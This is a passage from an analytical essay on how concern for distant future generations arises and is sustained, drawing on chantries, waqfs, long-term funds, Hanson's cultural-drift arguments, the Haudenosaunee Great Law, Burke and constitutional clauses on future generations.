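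Leeson argues that founders solved this problem by giving other people a reason to catch cheating. In the fourteenth century John de Causton, a London merchant, endowed the nuns of St Helen's in Bishopsgate to pay for a priest at the church of St Mary at Hill. If the nuns failed to pay for half a year, the property would go to the rector and four parishioners of St Mary's. Under the terms of Thomas Stowe's chantry of 1423, the endowment would pass from St Bartholomew's Priory to a religious fraternity if the priory failed in its duties, and then to St Paul's Cathedral if the fraternity failed too. St Paul's therefore also had a reason to watch the priory, because exposing it would make the cathedral next in line for the property. Smaller lapses brought fines. A Bristol priory agreed in 1400 to pay forty pence for every day it missed a Mass without good reason, half to the mayor and half to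 the churchwardens.

A priest's neighbours were best placed to notice if he was missing, so founders made him useful to them. He had to help the parish priest with other services, and if he stayed away, the parish might have to hire someone else. He often said his own Mass early in the morning, which suited labourers who could not come later. William Canynges, who founded two chantries in Bristol in the 1460s, paid the mayor to audit them every year. He also gave the mayor the right to choose the priests, so a mayor who caught one stealing might be able to give the job to a friend.

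Leeson sees the benefits to later parishioners as wages for keeping watch, but they would also have appealed to a founder who was fond of the parish and hoped that people's great-grandchildren would enjoy the early Mass. We cannot tell from the contracts which motive founders had. A gift that brought the founder nothing would be more revealing, but founders who left yearly bread or money for the poor expected prayers in return, and people thought that the prayers of the poor were especially effective.

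### What happened in 1547

The incentives worked fairly well for a long time. Leeson uses the historian Alan Kreider's figures on 554 chantries licensed in four English counties between 1279 and 1534. Of these, 253 (46%) were still operating just before the government abolished chantries. Of the 232 dating from before 1349, 88 (38%) were still operating after about two centuries. If closures were spread evenly, about half a per cent of chantries closed each year, and at that rate roughly one in a hundred would have lasted a thousand years.

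The figures probably understate how well founders kept trustees honest, because some people obtained a licence but never founded the chantry, and other chantries failed when the Black Death reduced rents and raised priests' wages. The figures also leave out the many unlicensed chantries, which may have done better or worse. Leeson prefers to judge the system by the fact that people, including clergy, who knew how other clergy behaved, kept founding chantries for almost 300 years. This is good evidence that the contracts usually held for the first few decades, which people could see, but weaker evidence that they held into a third century.

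Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1534 and dissolved the monasteries within a few years. By the late 1540s the government was condemning belief in purgatory as superstition, and acts of Parliament in 1545 and 1547 abolished the chantries and confiscated their endowments. Founders had guarded against any one dishonest trustee by naming a rival who would profit from exposing him. But the rivals were other monasteries, parishes and town governments, all subject to the same king, and their rivalry gave no protection once none of them could lawfully provide the Masses. The arrangement depended on a shared belief in purgatory, and founders had no way to protect their endowments if that belief was lost.

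In England the belief and the money disappeared together, but in Turkey a practice outlasted its purpose. Some mosque founders had required congregations to pray for the health of the reigning sultan. According to Kuran, congregations at some Anatolian mosques were still doing so half a century after Turkey abolished the monarchy.

The historian W. K. Jordan, who studied gifts and bequests made in ten English counties between 1480 and 1660, argued in 1959 that donors gave much more to schools, almshouses and the poor once they could no longer buy Masses. That would fit the mixed account, in which donors with the same near motive gave to something else. But prices rose severalfold in those years, and W. G. Bittle and R. T. Lane calculated in 1976 that giving had fallen after adjusting for inflation. It is therefore easier to establish that donors changed what they supported than that they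 became more generous.

### The endowments that are still here

Merton College, Oxford, has had students since the thirteenth century. Its statutes of 1264 resembled a waqf deed so closely that, according to one legal scholar whom Kuran cites, they could have passed for one if they had been in Arabic. Survivorship bias may well lead visitors to conclude that medieval founders cared about students of the distant future, because people don't visit the endowments that failed.

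The bias affects judgments about founders' motives as well as about how long endowments last. An endowment is more likely to survive if living people still want what it provides. People still want universities, but few English parishes would now pay for a daily Mass for Thomas Halleway. The surviving endowments therefore make past founders look more public-spirited than most of them were. Similarly, anyone who judges waqfs by the buildings still standing in Istanbul is mostly judging the work of sultans and their families.

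Adıgüzel and Kuran avoided most of this problem by sampling deeds, which courts recorded when a waqf began, whatever became of it later. Kreider's licences have the same advantage. Some bias may remain, since about a third of Istanbul's deeds are missing, but fires and other disasters seem to have destroyed most of the lost registers, regardless of how generous the founders were.

### The dead hand

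The French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot argued in "Fondation", a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*, that even a founder who sincerely wanted to help later generations could harm them. *Turgot, the Fondations and the question of social needs* explains that he judged foundations only by their usefulness to the public. He objected that they locked up capital and encouraged idleness. He also thought that founders could neither pass on their enthusiasm to later administrators nor foresee what people would need. He pointed out that Europe was still full of leper hospitals, although leprosy had almost disappeared. If everyone who had ever lived had been given a tomb, he wrote, the living would have had to clear the tombs away to grow food. Turgot concluded that governments had every right to reform or abolish old foundations.

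Kuran makes a similar complaint about the waqf. Caretakers had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, so they could adapt to a changing economy only by bending the rules, which weakened respect for the law. By the nineteenth century, waqfs seemed so inadequate that governments could easily take them over.

This criticism suggests another way to judge founders' motives. Someone who wants to help the people of 2400 should let trustees change the plan, because the trustees of 2400 will know what those people need. A founder who is more interested in getting his own way will fix the details. In about 1390 Roger Holme, who paid for seven priests at St Paul's, specified which Mass each of them should say on each day of the week. But an unselfish founder might also give strict instructions, because they make cheating easier to spot, and trustees who are free to change a fund's purpose may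 change it to suit themselves.

English law has long treated gifts to the public differently from gifts to one's own family. Under the rule against perpetuities, which judges developed after the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682, a private gift had to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone alive when it was made. But charities could last forever, and if a charity's purpose became impossible, a court could redirect the money to a similar purpose.

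Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, went almost as far as the rule allowed. He left his family about £100,000 and told trustees to invest the rest, some £600,000, until every son and grandson living at his death had died, and then to pass it to his descendants. The courts upheld the will, but in 1800 Parliament restricted such schemes, and by the time the trust ended in the 1850s, legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the growth. Thellusson had put descendants he would never meet ahead of his own sons. But he left the fortune to the eldest male line of each son's family, so it seems more likely that he wanted to found great family dynasties than that he cared about the far future.

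### Funds for people not yet born

Some modern funds exist explicitly to benefit future people. The largest is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in which the state invests its oil and gas revenue. Its managers say their task is to build wealth for future generations. Since 2017, Norwegian governments have aimed to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, the real return they expect it to earn, so the capital should last indefinitely.

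Norwegians don't receive prayers or protection from a sultan in return for saving this money. Living people do benefit, though, because spending it all at once would push up prices and damage other industries. The formula for the price of Masses also gives a rough measure of what they give up. With a 3% return, a voter who expects to live another 30 years and cares about nobody who comes later should want to spend 5.1% of the original capital every year and leave nothing. By accepting 3%, this voter gives up about two-fifths of that income. A voter with 60 years to live could take only 3.6% a year, and so gives up about a sixth.

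Purely self-interested voters would not choose this rule unless they believed politicians would waste whatever they were allowed to spend. But many of the people who will benefit in the next 60 years are the voters' own children and grandchildren, so concern for family could explain much of the support for the rule. We therefore can't tell from the rule how much Norwegians care about people living centuries from now.

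The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a clearer case, though a tiny one by comparison. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, launched it in 2021 to invest donations until they can do the most good, which could be centuries from now. The eventual beneficiaries are strangers, and donors receive no income from the fund. They may get tax relief, but they could get that by giving to a charity that helps people now. The best self-interested explanation is that donors want to improve their reputation. Kuran compares waqf founders with donors who have their names put on university buildings, and people who support this fund may similarly win the admiration of friends who share their views. They would enjoy that admiration while they were alive, but a desire for it would be a much weaker explanation for anonymous gifts.

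So self-interest explains this fund less well than it explains chantries or ordinary waqfs, and at least some of its donors probably care about people in the far future. But those people may never receive the money. The Halleways' neighbours could complain if the priest failed to appear, whereas the people this fund is meant for do not exist yet, so someone else will have to monitor it on their behalf.

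## Does competition between cultures favour those that plan far ahead?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, finds it puzzling that so few funds save for strangers centuries away. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* (2018), he points out that nations, religions, firms and families have long competed to make later generations resemble them, and that most competitors lose. Hanson thinks the survivors mostly neglect the distant future, although one might expect such competition to favour those that plan well for it. His main evidence is that investment returns have long exceeded economic growth. A religion or a nation that reinvested its income for centuries could therefore own an ever larger share of the world, yet few seem to try.

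### What 300 years of saving could buy

One unit of money that earns 3% a year after inflation grows in 300 years to

1.03^300 ≈ 7,100

If the economy grows by 2% a year, it becomes about 380 times as large over the same period, so the saver's share of it rises nearly nineteenfold. Small annual losses greatly reduce the final sum, as the table shows for a fund that earns 3%.

| What happens to the fund | One unit after 300 years |
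|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 7,100 |
| The state taxes a fifth of its income | 1,230 |
| Managers cost it one percentage point of its return | 380 |
| It has to spend 5% of its assets every year | 0.0015 |
| War or theft has a 1% chance each year of taking everything | 7,100 with a probability of 5%, otherwise nothing |

Real funds have done much worse than the first row. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston to invest for 200 years. By 1990 the funds held $2.3 million and $5 million. Their real returns were 1.8% and 2.2% a year, according to figures in the online discussion of another of Hanson's posts, *A Rational Altruist Punch in the Stomach*. At 3%, they would have been five to ten times as large, although Franklin had told the cities to spend part of the money after a century. In the same discussion, the writer Gwern cites Wellington Burt's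 estate, which lost about three-quarters of its real value during almost a century of American growth, without any war or scandal.

Gwern also cites an estimate that 99% of organisations fail within a century, which implies a risk of about 4.5% a year, more than a 3% return can make up for. The economist Philip Trammell replied that closures often have a common cause. A conquest that closes a thousand funds at once is a single event, so counting each closure separately can make the yearly risk look much too high. The English chantries fit this pattern, as about half a per cent closed each year until the government abolished all the rest together. A fund with a yearly risk of half a per cent has a 22% chance of lasting 300 years, and its average result is still almost 1,600 units. Risk can explain why a cautious family wouldn't start such a fund, but it is a weaker explanation for why a large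 religion wouldn't start hundreds of them in different countries.

The law is another obstacle. From 1936 the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts that were to grow for 500 or 1,000 years. *Let Us Give To Future*, also by Hanson, quotes an economist who told a Pennsylvania court in 1977 that the trusts "would absolutely own the world". The trusts survived, but they had to pay out their income every year. American private foundations must now spend at least 5% of their assets annually, and Hanson argues in *Unleash Capitalism* (2025) that this rule stops them from growing. A reader asked why no such fund had taken over in Australia, where some charitable trusts are allowed to save everything. But American tax breaks also strongly encourage foundations to save, according to Galle (2021) in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, because they are worth more the longer the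 money stays unspent.

If the law is what prevents saving, high returns are poor evidence that nobody cares. They are ambiguous for another reason too. People in a growing economy expect their descendants to be richer, and an extra dollar helps a rich person less than a poor one. Economists usually write the return that savers require as

r = δ + ηg

where g is the growth of income per person, η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the discount for distance in time alone. Suppose r is 3% and g is 2%. If η is 1, then δ is 1%, and savers are neglecting the future somewhat, as Hanson thinks. If η is 1.5, δ is zero. Economists commonly use values of η between 1 and 2, so a 3% return could occur even if people gave the welfare of later generations full weight.

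Someone who cares about other people may also prefer to give now. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2026) compares spending $10 billion on the best health charities today with investing it for a century. The investment would grow to $8.68 trillion, but if poor countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life will cost $7.5 million instead of at most $5,500, so the larger sum would save 36% fewer lives. The result depends heavily on the growth forecast, but it shows that a person can choose not to invest for later giving and still care about future people.

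### Do genes set the discount rate?

Hanson suggests three reasons why cultures save so little. One is that genes still control how much people discount the future, even though culture now changes much faster than genes. A child gets half of a parent's genes and a grandchild gets a quarter, so natural selection should lead people to value a benefit to a descendant half as much with each further generation. They would value a benefit to a great-grandchild at 1/8 of the same benefit to themselves, and a benefit to a descendant ten generations away at 1/1,024.

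Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, turned this rule into an interest rate. He considered a mother who can either use something now or invest it for her daughter, who will get the return when she reaches her mother's present age. At the same age, the two can expect to have equally many more children, so the only difference that matters is relatedness. The investment has to double before the mother's genes gain from it. If selection has already shaped people's preferences as far as it can, the long-term interest rate should be

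i = (ln 2)/T + p

where T is the length of a generation and p is the long-run growth rate of the population, which was close to zero for most of human history. With a generation of 28.9 years, i is 2.4%, which Rogers rounds to about 2%.

This rate could explain why people pass up a return of 2%, but not a return of 3%. Over ten generations, one unit invested at 3% grows to about 5,100, and 1/1,024 of that is still about five times the original unit. The halving rule also applies only to a benefit that a single descendant receives. In a population of constant size, people have on average two children, four grandchildren and, if their descendants do not marry each other, 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. Their shares of 1/1,024 add up to one. Selection would therefore not discount a benefit that they could all enjoy in full and outsiders could not, such as a custom of helping cousins.

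A reader of Hanson's post objected that ageing explains discounting better than relatedness. The reader argued that people give to their children rather than keep resources for themselves in forty years because they will be old by then, and that this would be true even if children were exact copies of their parents. Rogers's calculations had already included ageing, which makes a woman of 20 value a benefit at age 40 at only about half its size. But ageing matters much less over several generations, because each one starts young. If children were exact copies of their parents, the first term in the formula would disappear and the long-term discount rate would be close to zero. So in this model, ageing can explain why a woman prefers a benefit now to one in old age, but relatedness is needed to explain why she discounts benefits in the next century.

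A more serious problem with the 2% estimate is that, as Robson and Szentes (2008) argue in a comment on Rogers's paper, it "does not follow" from his premises. A 20-year-old mother who saves until her newborn daughter is 20 needs a return of about 3.5% to break even, while a 30-year-old mother who saves until her daughter is 30 needs only 2.3%, and one market cannot offer both rates. In Robson and Szentes's own example, mothers give only to very young daughters, and the rate depends on how much extra resources improve survival at each age. Theorists also disagree about who should be most impatient. Rogers predicts young adults, but *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across age.

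Interest rates also do not behave as though genes had fixed them. Rogers expected the real rate to stay roughly constant, but *Eight Centuries of Global Real Interest Rates* (2020), by the historian Paul Schmelzing, found that it has fallen by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year since the late Middle Ages, or several points in all. Rogers accepted that a model based on natural selection will predict less accurately where people learn their time preferences from their culture, but he thought the difference might be small. But the schoolchildren in Istanbul became more willing to wait after a few weeks of lessons, so any control that genes have must be fairly loose.

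### Bad plans and slow learning

Another of Hanson's explanations is that people are bad at making long-term plans, and cultures have learned not to trust such plans. He notes that projects costing more than a billion dollars account for 8% of the world's production, usually run late and over budget, and mostly cost more than they are worth. In *Long Views Are Coming* (2018), he blames incentives. A manager whose five-year plan fails may lose his job, but one with a fifty-year plan can have a comfortable career and retire before anyone finds out it was wrong.

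Evidence from foundations partly supports him. Galle compared tax returns with data on donors and found that when a foundation's last living donor dies, its administrative costs rise by about 12% relative to its grants, as one would expect if managers spend more on themselves once the donor is no longer there to monitor them. However, the share of assets that the foundation pays out each year also falls by about 7%. The managers are saving more than they did under the donor, perhaps because a larger fund keeps them employed for longer. Such saving is far-sighted, but it is weak evidence that the managers care about people living in 2400.

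Hanson leans towards a third explanation, that cultures learn slowly. They have found methods that work for a few particular purposes, but not yet a general way to make and carry out long-term plans. This explanation is hard to distinguish from the claim that people plan badly, since both predict the same failures today. But if cultures are learning slowly, their planning should eventually improve.

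### Children and converts

Hanson allows one fairly clear exception to the neglect. Religions and political movements spend a great deal on teaching the young, winning converts and keeping them, and farming societies also encouraged large families and war. These investments are hard to embezzle and can grow faster than money. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years, or growing by about 3.5% a year. If they kept this up for 300 years, each group would be almost 33,000 times as large, more than four times the growth of money invested at 3% a year.

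A belief can spread over centuries because it leads people to have more children, even if none of the parents planned for it to spread. Suppose that two sects start with equal numbers, and one teaches that children are a blessing while the other praises celibacy. After a few centuries, nearly all the surviving believers will belong to the first, even if its members never thought further ahead than the next baptism. A missionary may likewise spread a religion while caring only about saving the person in front of him. *Cultural Evolution and its Discontents* argues more generally that the systems of ideas that survive are those that were good at protecting and reproducing themselves, and that they evolved "blindly".

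One can distinguish concern for the future from the effects of selection by looking at what else a tradition does for later generations. People who cared about their descendants' lives would want them to have fertile soil and sound public finances as well as the right creed. Selection favours whatever helps a tradition spread, and clean water in 2400 would give a sect no advantage because its rivals would benefit equally. Hanson's list contains fertility, conversion and war, all of which increase one group's numbers relative to others. This pattern fits selection better than concern. The two can combine, however, because a sect that taught real love for its future members might raise more of them.

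### Will far-sighted groups win in the end?

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually favour groups that plan far ahead. Foragers planned for little longer than a hunt, and it took a lot of cultural selection before farmers could save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Modern organisations plan a few years ahead. If competition continues, he expects some groups to learn to plan much further ahead and come to dominate, and he calls the date when this happens "Long View Day". He suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could help by rewarding accurate long-term forecasts. If ordinary people still insisted on acting for the short term, organisations might need more freedom from human control, which he admits gives him pause.

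Reinvestment is one way competition could come to favour cultures that plan far ahead. A fund that reinvested its returns and grew faster than the economy would own a growing share of the world's capital, until capital was so plentiful that returns fell to the economy's rate of growth. With returns that low, investors would have reason to care about distant results. Interest rates have fallen over a long period, as one would expect if this process had already begun, though safer property and better banks could also have caused the fall.

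However, with returns of 3% and growth of 2%, a fund that started with a millionth of the world's capital would need about 1,350 years to own half of it. If it had a 0.5% risk of being wiped out each year, its chance of surviving that long would be roughly one in 850. Gwern adds that large fortunes attract enemies, as the English Church's did when it owned roughly a quarter of the country. Trammell doubts that the risk must rise with size. An institution that survives may also have abandoned its purpose. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that many countries and institutions have lasted for centuries only by completely changing their values.

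Selection between groups also does not easily reward a benefit that arrives late. Suppose a nation gives up a tenth of a percentage point of growth each year for a project that will produce no benefits for 300 years. By then the nation will be 26% smaller than a rival that did nothing, so the project must increase its size by more than a third to catch up. Before then, the rival may conquer the nation and take the project. Neighbours also have no success to copy until the benefits arrive.

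Selection between groups is slow even when benefits come sooner. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how quickly the extinction of groups could spread a useful custom, and found that it would take at least 500 to 1,000 years. Groups must also stay different for that long, even though people marry out, move away and imitate each other. Cultural group selection may still explain how religions came to support honest trade, because traders benefit from honesty within their own lifetimes.

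If far-sighted groups did win, they would not necessarily be kind. Hanson expects successful competitors to use altruism mainly to gain prestige or make useful deals. An empire that planned for a thousand years of its own rule would be very far-sighted, but its planning might leave its future subjects worse off.

### Cultural drift

Hanson's forecast depends on competition continuing, but he now thinks much of it has stopped. He calls the result "cultural drift", meaning changes in a culture's basic values that selection no longer corrects. *Our Big Oops* argues that three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease soon destroyed those whose customs stopped working. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by elites across the world. Peace and wealth protect this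 elite culture from the consequences of its mistakes, while activists change its values faster than ever.

He uses companies as a small-scale comparison. On The Jim Rutt Show (2024), he said that industries improve mainly because good firms replace bad ones, and that the culture inside an existing firm usually gets worse even though managers have the power and incentive to fix it. If the world had only one culture and it got worse in the same way, there would be no competing culture to replace it.

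Hanson thinks some of the drift is a return to human nature. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he says that people naturally tend to ignore the future and that culture made them attend to it. This is a strong version of the transmitted view, and it predicts that concern for the future will fade as selection weakens. Hanson's best evidence of drift is the fall in birth rates, but people can have fewer children for many reasons, including a wish to give each child a better start. Norway's oil fund and the Patient Philanthropy Fund were both set up during the period when, if he is right, people should have been losing interest in future generations.

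Critics have questioned other parts of the argument. Hanson expects innovation to stop as the population shrinks, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Boyd's view that scientific institutions have made progress depend much less on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it always has. Hanson replies that people value things about their present culture and would lose them, just as Romans who liked their culture had reason to stop a Christian one from replacing it. This gives members of a culture a good reason to want it to last, but the reason comes from what they value rather than from selection.

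## How did duties to distant generations become an explicit teaching, and does that origin undermine them?

People sometimes inherit, as part of their culture, an explicit duty to those who will live after them. Such a teaching is easier to trace than a private feeling because someone eventually writes it down. The most widely quoted example comes from the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of peoples from what is now New York State whom the French called the Iroquois. The best-known written version of their founding law, the Great Law of Peace, includes duties to the unborn. It does not contain the rule that campaigners and companies often attribute to the law, which is that leaders must consider how every decision will affect the seventh generation to come.

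### What chiefs owe the unborn

Parker (1916), in *The Constitution of the Five Nations*, explains that certain chiefs memorized the law and passed it on orally, using belts and strings of shell beads as reminders. Parker, the archaeologist of the New York State Museum, worked largely from a manuscript by Seth Newhouse, a Mohawk. Albert Cusick, an Onondaga-Tuscarora authority on the law, spent more than a month correcting the manuscript.

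In law 28, chiefs installing a new colleague tell him to forget his own interests and think of both the living and later generations, including those "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". Law 57 compares the five original nations to five arrows bound together and requires them to legislate in the interest of future generations. The Mohawk newspaper Indian Time (2021) reprinted law 61, which applies when a calamity threatens "the generations rising and living". Anyone able to climb to the top of the great tree that symbolises the peace may then look for approaching evil and call to the people below.

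These instructions call for far-future concern in the full sense, since the chief gets nothing from the unborn in return. But they cover only the unborn "of the future Nation". Parker also quotes a rule that if a foreign nation still refused to join the peace after three councils and three final requests, a war captain would club its chief to death and begin a war of conquest.

The law also let later generations change it, which the founders of chantries and waqfs seldom allowed. Chiefs could vote for amendments, and every five years the nations were to ask one another whether they still agreed. If any nation disagreed, the law would dissolve. Such provisions make sense if the aim is to help later people and not just to control them.

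This wording is hard to date. Murphy, in *About the Iroquois Constitution*, gives estimates for the confederacy's founding from 1390 to about 1500, while the Onondaga chief Oren Lyons puts it about a thousand years ago. Parker notes that a Mohawk leader known as King Hendrick mentioned the bound arrows to a British official in 1755, so that image is at least that old. This doesn't prove that the duty to future generations already went with it.

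### Where the seventh generation came from

Parker's text uses the number seven to describe a chief's skin, which must be "seven spans" thick to withstand anger and criticism. In *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, Wood suspects that somebody misremembered this detail or made up the rule. He notes that the American company Seventh Generation, which sells detergent and nappies, got its name from a Native American employee who believed she was quoting the Great Law.

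Dated statements suggest when the phrase "seventh generation" became popular. In April 1979 the Six Nations Council passed a declaration on pollution and nuclear power (Haudenosaunee, 1979) that refers to a duty to "the generations yet unborn" but gives no number. A year later, in *An Iroquois perspective* (1980), Lyons called concern for the seventh generation one of the first mandates that chiefs receive. He repeated the idea on television in July 1991, in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Oren Lyons the Faithkeeper* (1991). LaDuke recalls in *Winona's Readings* that a proposed "Seventh-Generation amendment" to the American constitution was a main reason she ran for vice president with the Green Party in 1996 and 2000. A journalist later quoted the rule in Smithsonian magazine's *On Climate Change* as a sentence from the Great Law itself.

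The phrase therefore seems to have spread widely between about 1980 and 2000, but Lyons may not have invented it. He learned the law as a chief, in a mostly oral tradition, and Parker printed only some versions of it. In *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, Lyons (2008) recites the seven spans and the seventh generation as two separate instructions from the confederacy's founder, so he was not mixing them up, although someone before him may have. Wood himself treats the question as open.

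A duty stated as a number of generations is less precise than it sounds, because a generation has no fixed length. Wood takes seven generations to mean 150 years or more. Law 28 sets no limit on how far into the future the duty extends.

In interview excerpts in the Schumacher Center for New Economics' *We Are the Seventh Generation*, Lyons also justifies the duty by saying that he is alive because people seven generations ago were looking out for him. On this view, each generation repays its ancestors by looking after its descendants.

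### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, connected ancestors and descendants in much the same way. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) he described society as a partnership of the living, the dead and those yet to be born. He compared English liberties to an entailed estate, which each generation must pass on intact. "People will not look forward to posterity, who never look backward to their ancestors," he wrote. This remark is an early statement of the transmitted view because it makes concern for later people depend on learned respect for earlier ones.

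Some experimental evidence supports this. The psychologists Hanne Watkins and Geoffrey Goodwin reported in 2020 that people who reflected on the sacrifices of past generations felt a stronger obligation to future ones. But feeling obligated during an experiment requires no sacrifice, and it is weak evidence of what people would do for posterity after a lifetime of such teaching.

Burke's opponents also appealed to later generations. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that every generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it. In a 1789 letter, Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years. He concluded that no debt or law should bind people for longer than that. Jefferson wanted to protect later people from their ancestors' borrowing, while Burke wanted them to inherit institutions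 that had worked.

### The discovery that humanity could end

Burke assumed there would always be someone to inherit. The historian Thomas Moynihan argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that for most of history Europeans had no clear idea of human extinction. Many believed that every possible kind of thing must exist at some time or place, so none could disappear for ever. The philosopher Denis Diderot thought humans might die out, but expected them to reappear after millions of years. In the 1780s Jefferson denied that any species had ever become extinct, and thought mammoths might still be living in the American north-west. Then in 1796 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared fossil bones with those of living elephants, and showed that mammoths were a separate species that had almost certainly died out. By 1826 Mary Shelley could publish *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that leaves one survivor.

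Moynihan distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. In a religious apocalypse, God brings the world to its proper end, rewards the good and punishes the wicked. If humanity dies out, nobody remains to judge whether anything was worthwhile, and nobody has promised that things will turn out well. People who think of the end as extinction have more reason to believe that preventing it is up to them.

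Other historians give different dates. Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), places the main change in the 1850s, when physicists concluded that the earth would eventually become too cold for life, and puts more weight than Moynihan on the decline of Christian belief. But both explain the new worry by new beliefs about the world, and neither claims that people had become kinder. A mother in 1700 could fear for her grandchildren without knowing that whole species die out, and learning of the mammoths' extinction could extend that fear to humanity. This fits the mixed account well. It also means that Moynihan's history concerns people's capacity to imagine the far future much more than their motive to act on it.

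### How future generations entered the law

The language of duties and rights came later. Lawyers and philosophers began to write much more about the rights of future generations in the 1970s, as people learned how badly industry was damaging the environment, according to *The Future Rights of Present Generations* on the IACL-AIDC Blog. In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Araujo and Koessler (2021) searched every written national constitution, past and present, for mentions of future generations. They found them in 81 of the 196 constitutions in force in 2021 (41%), up from a handful.

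*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes how constitutional references to future generations changed. Until 1989 most were in preambles, near words such as "liberty" and "posterity". From 1990 drafters increasingly put them in the main text, usually as duties of the state and often in articles about the environment.

The increase was especially large in Africa, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, where many states were writing new constitutions. Araujo and Koessler suggest that drafters took universalist language from international treaties, partly to show foreign governments that their states now belonged to the same community. Donors also encouraged them, and the International Monetary Fund urged Niger to set up a fund for future generations. This is cultural transmission between peers, in which governments copy wording from those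 whose approval they want. But because a government can copy a clause to improve its reputation, the count of 81 is better evidence that the wording spread than that concern for future generations did.

World leaders at the General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) without a vote in September 2024, as part of *The Pact for the Future* (United Nations, 2024). The declaration defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist, and acknowledges that "some cultures and religions" already seek to protect them. Most of its commitments, such as peace, gender equality and better schools, would benefit people alive now. Governments merely took note of a proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations, and agreed to review their progress during the Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in 2028. According to the United Nations record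 of the meeting, one delegate complained that no member was satisfied with the Pact and asked for more negotiations.

### Did the wording change anything?

Araujo and Koessler looked at what happened in four countries with especially strong provisions.

| Country | Provision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The state must protect the environment, with responsibility towards future generations | In 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of a climate law that lacked measures for cutting emissions after 2030 |
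| Norway | Everyone has a right to a healthy environment, which the state must safeguard for later generations too | The Supreme Court agreed that the article has legal force, but set a very high threshold for using it |
| Hungary | Several articles protect natural resources and cultural heritage for later generations | An ombudsman investigates complaints and joins court cases, with weaker powers than a predecessor had |
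| Brazil | The state must preserve the environment for present and future generations | A Supreme Court justice ordered a plan against deforestation, but a colleague's request for more information paused the ruling |

The clearest practical effect was in Germany, where parliament raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65% within months of the ruling. Yet the judges relied mainly on the freedom of living people, some of whom would face much harsher restrictions after 2030 if the country put off most of its cuts. The people who went to court, like the rivals who watched over a chantry, had their own interests to defend.

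Luísa Netto argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Struggle Is Now* (2025) that lawyers often exaggerate what these texts have achieved. Many cite the *Urgenda* case, in which Dutch courts ordered the government to cut emissions, as a victory for future generations, but the Supreme Court treated the emissions as a problem for people already alive. Netto also doubts that "future generations" is precise enough to be a legal category, and asks what interest an unborn child in Sweden shares with one in Guinea. Nolan, in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, finds that such cases have increased sharply but that unclear definitions have hampered them. Fuente Bravo found many references to future generations in the constitutions of Council of Europe member states, but "almost non-existent" practice.

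It would be hard to measure the effect of the wording even if courts enforced it more often, because states that adopt such clauses may already care more about the environment than others, and many adopted them as part of an entirely new constitution. The German ruling avoids some of this difficulty, because the judges explained that they could enforce the environmental article and used it to interpret other rights. So the wording can matter when a living person can sue the state over it, but there is little sign that the phrase has changed conduct by itself.

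### Valuing what we inherit

So far, this report has described culture only as something that causes people to care about later generations. Two philosophers argue that it also gives them a reason to care.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher would see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years, and even teaching or writing might seem pointless. Scheffler adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have another baby but everyone alive will reach old age, so readers' distress could not be about their children dying young. If people would still despair, they must care whether strangers live after them.

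Scheffler explains this by what it means to value something. If a violinist loves the music she plays but sees no reason for anyone to play it after her death, she hardly seems to value it. Most of what people value in this way came from others, and its survival depends on people they will never meet. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he adds that self-interest, love for humanity and reciprocity give people reasons to care about future generations. Later generations need the living to leave them a habitable world, and the living need later generations for many of their own projects to make sense.

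On this account, a person's culture provides the reason to care about distant generations as well as the motive. Someone raised in a different tradition would have a different but no less genuine reason.

Scheffler's prediction about despair may be wrong. Susan Wolf, in a reply printed with his lectures, suggests that people facing humanity's end might find purpose in looking after one another. Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, points out that friendship and music could still be worthwhile. Nobody can test the prediction by experiment, and the case of Camping's followers doesn't test it either, because they expected to go to heaven.

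It is also unclear how far ahead Scheffler's reasons extend. Everyone who thinks about it knows that humanity will die out eventually, yet few people stop working because of that. They may only need to believe that what they value will outlast them by a few centuries. If the people of 2400 have no interest in violins, parliaments or prayer, someone who cares about posterity only for the sake of these practices has little reason to care about those people.

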